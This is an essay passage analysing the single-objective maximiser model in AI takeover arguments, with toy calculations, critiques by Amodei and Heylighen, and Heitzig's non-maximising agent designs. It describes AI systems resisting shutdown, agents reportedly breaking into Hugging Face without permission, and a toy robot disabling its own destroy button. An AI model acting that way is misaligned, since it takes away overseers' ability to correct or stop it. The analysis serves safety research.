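None of this settles what happens when an agent wants power for some reasons and has other reasons not to take it. Suppose an operator tries to switch off an AI that has three aims. Resisting would gain it 7 points by letting it finish its task and 5 by letting it keep a useful database, so it would gain 12 in all. It would lose 5*w* points through its third aim, deference to its operators, where *w* is the weight on that aim. The AI resists if

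12 − 5*w* > 0

or in other words if *w* is below 2.4.

If the operator is safe, it is because one of the AI's aims is deference. If the third aim were keeping tidy files, the AI would have three reasons to resist instead of two. Adding a fourth aim that would gain 3 points from resistance raises the threshold for *w* from 2.4 to 3. Having more aims helps only if at least one of them counts strongly enough against resistance. Thorstad's reluctance to rob banks likewise depends on his having an aim that counts strongly enough against robbery.

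A weight that was large enough before can be too small when the stakes rise. If resisting let the AI finish a hundred times as much work and keep a hundred such databases, it would gain 1,200 points, and *w* would have to be at least 240. Thorstad calls this possibility rapid swamping. A designer could prevent it by giving deference strict priority over the other aims.

Aims that depend on the situation bring a different problem. Suppose the weight on deference is usually high but falls below the threshold in 5% of situations. Over 100 independent situations, the chance that the AI resists at least once is

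1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

This figure depends heavily on the 100 situations being independent. If whatever lowers the weight is present in all of them or in none, the chance is only 5%. A single act of resistance may also do little harm, and developers who catch it can learn from it. But where one failure would be irreversible, it isn't enough for an AI to be safe on average, and the average is a poor guide when the AI's aims depend on context.

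The argument also depends on how long the AI's aims last. An AI that cares only about a task due in an hour gains nothing from still being on tomorrow. It might resist being shut down during that hour, but it has no reason to spend years building defences. The more alarming versions of the argument, in which an AI gathers power for a long time before using it, depend on the AI having an aim that lasts that long, though it can have other aims too.

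Thorstad doubts that training would get the weights wrong by enough to matter. An AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but nobody would need to worry about it. He thinks the familiar cases of AIs learning the wrong goal mostly involve very simple systems, and that language models understand what people want well enough to avoid such errors. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an AI is told to cure cancer quickly, so it gives everyone tumours in order to run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by now an old model, whether it would do that, and it refused on moral grounds. Its refusal shows that it can recognise a bad plan when somebody describes one, but what a model says it would do is weak evidence about *w*. Neth mentions some evidence that current language models resist shutdown in tests, and says it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

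### A thousand goals instead of one

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, criticised the single-objective model in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that arguments for AI takeover depend on a hidden assumption that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal", which they pursue in a clean, calculating way. He said that Anthropic's researchers had found models to be far more psychologically complex than that.

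Amodei still sees ways AI could be dangerous. He thinks a model might pick up the idea of rebellion from the many stories in which AIs rebel. It might take a moral idea to an extreme and decide, for example, that people deserve to be exterminated for how they treat animals. Training might also leave it with a paranoid or violent personality. He allows that a model could seek power because it has a power-hungry character, without having reasoned that power would serve its goals.

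These risks don't depend on a single objective or on any theorem about maximisers, so they are harder to dismiss by attacking the single-objective model. They are also much less general. The instrumental argument was supposed to apply to almost any capable agent, whereas a particular training process may or may not produce a violent personality. Developers can look for such a personality but may fail to detect it.

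Some readers complained that Amodei had attacked a straw man. One suspected a non sequitur, because power is useful whether or not AIs are obsessive. The straw man charge is fair in the case of Nate Soares, who expects the first artificial minds to be a mess inside. It is less fair for the literature in general, because the paperclip maximiser has a single narrow goal, and the agents in Tarsney's work and in that of Turner and colleagues each have one function. Amodei's description fits these models quite well, but it doesn't fit every argument that people have used them to make.

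His critics' better reply is that a thousand alien goals are as dangerous as one. An AI that wants a thousand strange things, none of them human welfare, has a thousand uses for the resources that people need. The shutdown example supports this, because a thousand aims that each gain 0.012 points from resistance add up to the same 12 points as before, so the threshold for *w* doesn't change. The two insatiable routines that left nothing for the third feature also support it.

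However, this argument depends mostly on the goals being alien. Suppose that each of the thousand goals had an independent 1% chance of being concern for people. There would then be a more than 99.99% chance that at least one of them was. Whether that would help depends on how the AI combines its goals. If it divides 1,000 units of resources among them by maximising a sum of square roots with equal weights, each goal gets one unit, including concern for people. If it maximises a plain sum, everything goes to whichever goal yields the most per unit, and people probably get nothing. Even one unit in a thousand could be plenty for people, but they could die if it left out something they need, such as air.

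So the reply is correct about goals that have nothing to do with us, and the disagreement is about whether training produces such goals. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that it does not. Living things have to keep rebuilding themselves or die, and natural selection gave them internal drives that serve as proxies for fitness, such as the taste that makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. Language models have no such history. Heylighen says their goals come from their users' prompts, so they have no drive of their own to survive, dominate or compete for resources. They have also absorbed human values from human writing, which in his view means their intelligence and their values are not independent.

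Heylighen also argues that a utility function covering every relevant consideration in the real world would be physically impossible to compute. A shopper choosing a product, for example, may care about its price, safety, beauty, durability and many other things, which interact in ways that nobody can list. He concludes that the scenario of convergent instrumental goals can't arise.

The point about drives does not refute the instrumental argument, which doesn't require an AI to value survival for its own sake. An AI asked to fetch coffee has a reason to stay on until it has done so. The agents that broke into Hugging Face apparently got their aim from the evaluation they were in, and they still sought access that nobody had given them.

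The computational argument counts against AIXI and other ideal maximisers, but much less against systems that plan approximately. A chess program that relies on rough estimates still protects its queen, because having one helps in most positions. An AI could likewise learn, without exact calculation, that money, access and staying switched on tend to be useful.

Heylighen has a stronger argument when he claims that language models absorb human values, which would make their goals less alien than those in the thousand-goals reply. But human writing also contains much ambition, deceit and revenge, along with the stories about rebellious machines that worry Amodei. Heylighen thinks the real challenge is making sure that models apply the ethical values they have learned. How often they will fail to do so depends on their training and has to be measured by testing, and in the shutdown example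 a failure rate of 5% was already too high.

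## What does the simplification cost, and what would giving it up cost?

Most of the harm from the single-objective model comes when people mistake it for a description of real systems. Critics say this causes several problems. Some have been documented, while others are so far supported only by plausible arguments.

### Unstated premises

Adam Shimi's *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* warns researchers about assumptions they never notice making. It gives the example of sociologists who ask children to sort their play into three preset categories, then treat the sorting as support for those categories. Forced-choice tests of language models' preferences can mislead in a similar way.

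Shimi lists six assumptions that work in most sciences but may fail for advanced AI, including that researchers can try again after a failure and that they can study a system in isolation. He doesn't mind if someone defends one of these assumptions, but he criticises people who never consider them.

The assumption that an AI is a maximiser is not on the list, although all six of Shimi's reasons for doubt refer to optimisation. For example, he thinks it is risky to study an AI in isolation because strong optimisation would exploit whatever the researchers left out. That follows if the AI searches for anything that raises its score, but a system made of habits might not search this way. Shimi also counts markets and cancer cells as systems that channel optimisation, so he doesn't need a single fixed utility function. His essay is a recorded case of a careful writer leaving this premise unexamined,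 but it has only been argued, not shown, that the omission has led anyone to a false conclusion.

### Preparing for the wrong failure

Researchers who picture a relentless maximiser will probably work on hidden goals and resistance to shutdown, and may neglect the accidents that Hägele and colleagues expect from inconsistent systems. Those accidents call for different precautions. Suppose, for example, that three copies of an AI check a design, and each misses 10% of the faults. If their misses are independent, a majority vote misses only 2.8% of the faults, because at least two copies must miss the same one. If the copies share an aim that makes them all pass the same faults, the vote still misses 10%.

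Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, thinks that research on the design of AI systems is lopsided too. In the discussion under *My lab's small AI safety agenda*, he says he is surprised by how little support there is for designs that don't maximise, which he attributes to the optimisation paradigm's strong influence on people's thinking. A commenter there is surprised by how much support there is. Neither counted projects, so this cost has also been argued for but not measured.

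### "It isn't a maximiser, so it's safe"

Critics of the model can make the opposite mistake of concluding that a system is harmless because it is not a maximiser. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* gives a small example of why this doesn't follow. Suppose three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and an AI stays on in two of them and is switched off in the third. A maximiser prefers to stay on in four of the six possible orders.

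A satisficer, unlike a maximiser, accepts any outcome that is good enough. If it picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3, it always stays on in the two orders where being off is worth 0, and stays on half the time in the other four. Overall, it stays on two-thirds of the time, as often as the maximiser. Even an agent that always picks the worst outcome stays on in four of the six orders.

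Heitzig told one commenter that he had not yet seen a formal argument that subgoals such as gaining power would emerge as readily in non-maximisers as in maximisers. This result is part of such an argument, though it still treats every order as equally likely.

At least one published argument, Heylighen's, mistakenly concludes that convergent instrumental goals can't arise because a complete utility function is impossible to compute. Agents broke into Hugging Face, and nobody has shown that they were maximising a single function.

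### Losing informed readers

People who know something about minds or machines may find the premise so implausible that they stop listening. One commenter on Heitzig's agenda objects that they are a general intelligence themselves and have no utility function. Heitzig says several senior psychologists told him they very much doubt that a reward function guides human behaviour.

The informed people in these cases reject the premise, but Heitzig and Amodei still worry about AI. Heylighen comes closer to rejecting the whole case for concern, though nobody seems to have measured how common his reaction is. It would be reasonable in someone who had heard only arguments about maximisers, because she would have no other reason to worry.

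### What we would lose without the model

Without the model, we would lose several theorems. For example, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about proxies assumes a robot that keeps going until it can't improve its score. If we know only that a robot has certain habits, we can't prove where it will stop.

We would also lose a convenient worst-case analysis. Suppose a developer runs an AI in a container with 100 exits. If she assumes that the AI will find any open exit, she has to close all 100, which also protects her from an AI that only tries a few out of habit. If she relies on the AI's habits instead, she has to learn which exits it tends to try, and check again after every round of training. Shimi points out that computer scientists often aim for the strongest possible guarantees because they can't model the exact conditions in which people will use an algorithm.

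More realistic models can be too flexible to be useful. Suppose an analyst thinks that a warehouse robot trades speed against care with one fixed weight. A few observed choices narrow the weight down, and the next choice could prove her wrong. If the weight can differ between parts of the warehouse, she can perfectly fit one observation from each of ten parts, whatever the robot does, but she can't predict what it will do in an eleventh.

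Inferring what a robot wants from its behaviour is even harder if the robot might be bad at getting what it wants. A robot that always puts crates on shelf A may want them there, or it may prefer anywhere else and reliably choose the worst option. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that choosing the simplest explanation is not enough to settle the matter.

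Biologists face the same difficulty. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, suggested that a faithful model of interacting and evolving species might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, many of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Levins thought that even if someone solved the equations, the answer would have no meaning for us.

Critics of shard theory, which explains behaviour by aims that depend on context, say it has yielded few new predictions. This seems fair, since the theory doesn't predict which habit the warehouse robot will follow when it finds a crate of glasses in the loading bay. To answer the criticism, proponents would have to predict this from the robot's training record. Defenders of the maximiser model similarly need to restrict the utility function.

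### An attempt to do without maximisation

Heitzig leads SatisfIA, a project to design AI agents that don't maximise. He believes that nobody can define human welfare well enough for a powerful AI to maximise it safely, so he concludes that no powerful AI should maximise anything. He thinks this is necessary for safety but not sufficient.

*Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* describes a design in which a person gives the agent an "aspiration", a set of constraints that the outcome should meet. Programmers hand-code the part of the agent that chooses actions and keep it separate from the agent's model of the world, so that training can't turn it into a maximiser.

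*Aspiration-based Q-Learning* explains the idea with apples. A maximiser picks as many as it can, a satisficer tries to pick at least, say, 10, and Heitzig's agent aims for 10 on average. Aiming for "at least 10" is still risky, because an agent could keep trying to raise its chance of reaching 10 forever, or even turn itself into a maximiser to make sure.

Hitting an average takes some planning. Suppose the agent wants its total over two days to average 10 apples. It will pick either 0 or 12 today, with equal chances, and can choose any average from 0 to 10 for tomorrow. If it subtracts today's apples from its target, it will aim for 10 tomorrow after picking 0, but for −2 after picking 12. It can't pick fewer than 0, so its total will be 10 in the first case and 12 in the second, an average of 11. If it aims for 4 tomorrow in either case, its total will average 10.

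Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, extend the method to several quantities at once. For example, an agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. At every step, their algorithm:

- works out a range of average totals that the agent can still reach;
- picks a candidate action freely;
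- mixes in other actions at random, so that the averages stay within the constraints.

It never combines the quantities into one score. Designers can use the free choice for safety, for instance by favouring actions similar to what people usually do.

Dima and colleagues prove that the agent will meet its constraints if they are feasible at the start. The computing time per step grows only in proportion to the number of actions. But the proof assumes that the agent knows all the relevant probabilities, that there are finitely many situations and that none of them recurs. The guarantee also covers only averages, so an agent required to average 10 apples could pick 0 half the time and 20 the other half. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that reduce this variation.

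Agents that aim for a target instead of a maximum do less well when they have to learn about their environment. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* reports promising results on simple repeated choices between options with uncertain payoffs, but poor ones on more complex tasks. A maximiser only has to learn which action is best. If two actions are worth 50 and 60 and it estimates them at 5 and 6, it still chooses correctly. An agent aiming for 55 needs to know the actual values. In the experiments, agents that underestimated the values collected too much reward early in each episode, then learned to avoid it later to compensate.

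### Is an aspiring agent a maximiser in disguise?

A commenter on Heitzig's agenda argues that the idea of an agent that optimises nothing is incoherent, and that some utility function describes the goal of any agent that never trades in circles at a loss. Heitzig replies that we can always construct such a function after seeing what a program does, but that this equivalence to a maximiser doesn't make the program one. He uses "maximizer" only for an agent that receives a function and searches for the action that scores highest on it.

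His reply is right, and the objection is weaker than he suggests. Suppose an agent accepts any gamble that averages 10 apples and rejects all others. It rejects a guaranteed 0 apples and a guaranteed 20 apples, but accepts a coin toss between them. No utility function over numbers of apples can rank the toss above both outcomes, because the toss's expected utility is the average of the two outcomes' utilities. A function that also scores the agent's own choices would fit this behaviour, but a function of that kind can be made to fit any behaviour.

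Whether the design is safer matters more. An agent that aims for an average is less likely than a maximiser to choose a plan just because it has overestimated the plan's value. But it might still build or hire a maximiser to do its work, a problem Heitzig's project has set aside for now.

The programme has since moved back towards a single function. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and its successor, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), propose an AI that tries to increase people's power to achieve whatever goals they might have. In the later paper, a person's power is

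*I* = log₂ Σ *C*²

where the sum runs over possible goals and *C* is roughly the probability that the person would achieve a goal if she had it. (The exponent can vary, but Heitzig and Potham favour 2.) Someone who can achieve any of four goals for certain has 2 bits of power. If each attempt succeeds only half the time, she has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. The full objective combines everyone's power over time and gives extra weight to people who have little.

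Heitzig and Potham's AI maximises their measure of power "softly", choosing better actions more often but not always. An action that scores one bit higher is 2^β times as likely to be chosen, which is twice as likely at β = 1 and 1,024 times as likely at β = 10. Heitzig and Potham want to limit β because their measure almost certainly omits some important aspects of power, and full maximisation could sacrifice them.

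Heitzig and Potham then analyse a robot that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. For most settings, it leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because destroying it would permanently remove the power that its help gives people. So a soft maximiser of human power may still resist being destroyed. The result comes from a toy model, and Heitzig and Potham call for thorough independent attempts to find flaws in the approach.

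### Robustness analysis

We can keep using the single-objective model without fully trusting it if we compare its results with those of other models that simplify the same problem differently. Levins recommended this approach in biology, where every usable model contained false assumptions. If the models all lead to a similar result, it probably doesn't depend on the details of any one of them. Levins called such a result a robust theorem.

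One of his examples is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to use a wider range of conditions. He derived it from a model with two distinct habitats and again from one with a continuous range of environments. In both, he assumed that evolution moves towards the best possible population and left out genetics. He therefore added a third model with explicit genes, which supported the same conclusion.

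Levins also describes a result that is not robust. In a standard model of population growth,

d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(*K* − *x*)/*K*

where *x* is the size of the population, *r* is its growth rate and *K* is the size that the environment can support. The model implies that fast-growing species have smaller populations on average, and a quite different model of predators and prey agrees. But in both, a high *r* also makes a population crash faster when it is too large, which may not be true of real species. Adding a constant rate of predation, *p*, can reverse the result. The population then settles at *K*(1 − *p*/*r*), so if *K* is 1,000 and *p* is 0.1, it settles at 500 when *r* is 0.2 and at 800 when *r* is 0.5.

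The power-seeking results have the same weakness. They still hold when a satisficer replaces the maximiser, but every version relies on the counting that Thorstad criticised. Dropping maximisation therefore makes little difference to this argument, but the results don't show that real AIs will avoid shutdown.

Philosophers disagree about how much agreement between models can prove. Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, questioned why a conclusion should be true just because several false models imply it. *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics* (2006) replies that looking for such agreement, known as robustness analysis, provides "if not confirmation, then something near enough". According to *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality*, Levins never meant robustness analysis to guarantee true results.

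Wimsatt's *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981) discusses a broader tradition of using several independent methods to establish the same thing. The methods needn't all be models, so an experiment can support a conclusion that models alone leave in doubt.

### A procedure for risk arguments

Suppose someone argues that a data-processing AI will take over idle computers without permission because they would help it finish on time. Finishing on time is worth 100 points. The AI has a 90% chance of finishing on time with its own computers and a 95% chance if it also takes the idle ones. A researcher can check the argument in five steps.

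1. Name the assumption. Here it is that the AI maximises its expected points for finishing on time and has no other aim.
2. Say what role the assumption plays. In Musgrave's terms, this could be a negligibility assumption, that any other aims hardly matter here.
3. Replace it. The researcher might try a satisficer that picks at random between options worth at least 85 points, an agent that aims for an average of 90, and a maximiser that also loses 10 points for using computers without permission.
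4. Derive the conclusion again. The original maximiser takes the computers, since 95 is more than 90. The satisficer takes them half the time, so over ten jobs there is a 99.9% chance that it takes them at least once. The agent that aims for 90 never takes them, because doing so would push its average too high. The maximiser with the second aim doesn't take them either, since it would get only 85 points.
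5. Report what changed. The conclusion survives for the satisficer if there are enough jobs. It fails for an agent that can hit its target with its own computers, and for any maximiser that would lose more than 5 points by taking the others. Other aims are therefore not negligible, and the researcher needs evidence about how strongly the AI cares about permission.

She should also look for assumptions that all the versions share. In each one, the agent treats taking the computers as an option and knows that it would help, which may not be true of a real system. More calculations with the same options can't test that assumption, but she could test it by giving a real system some work in an isolated network with idle computers and recording whether it tries to use them.
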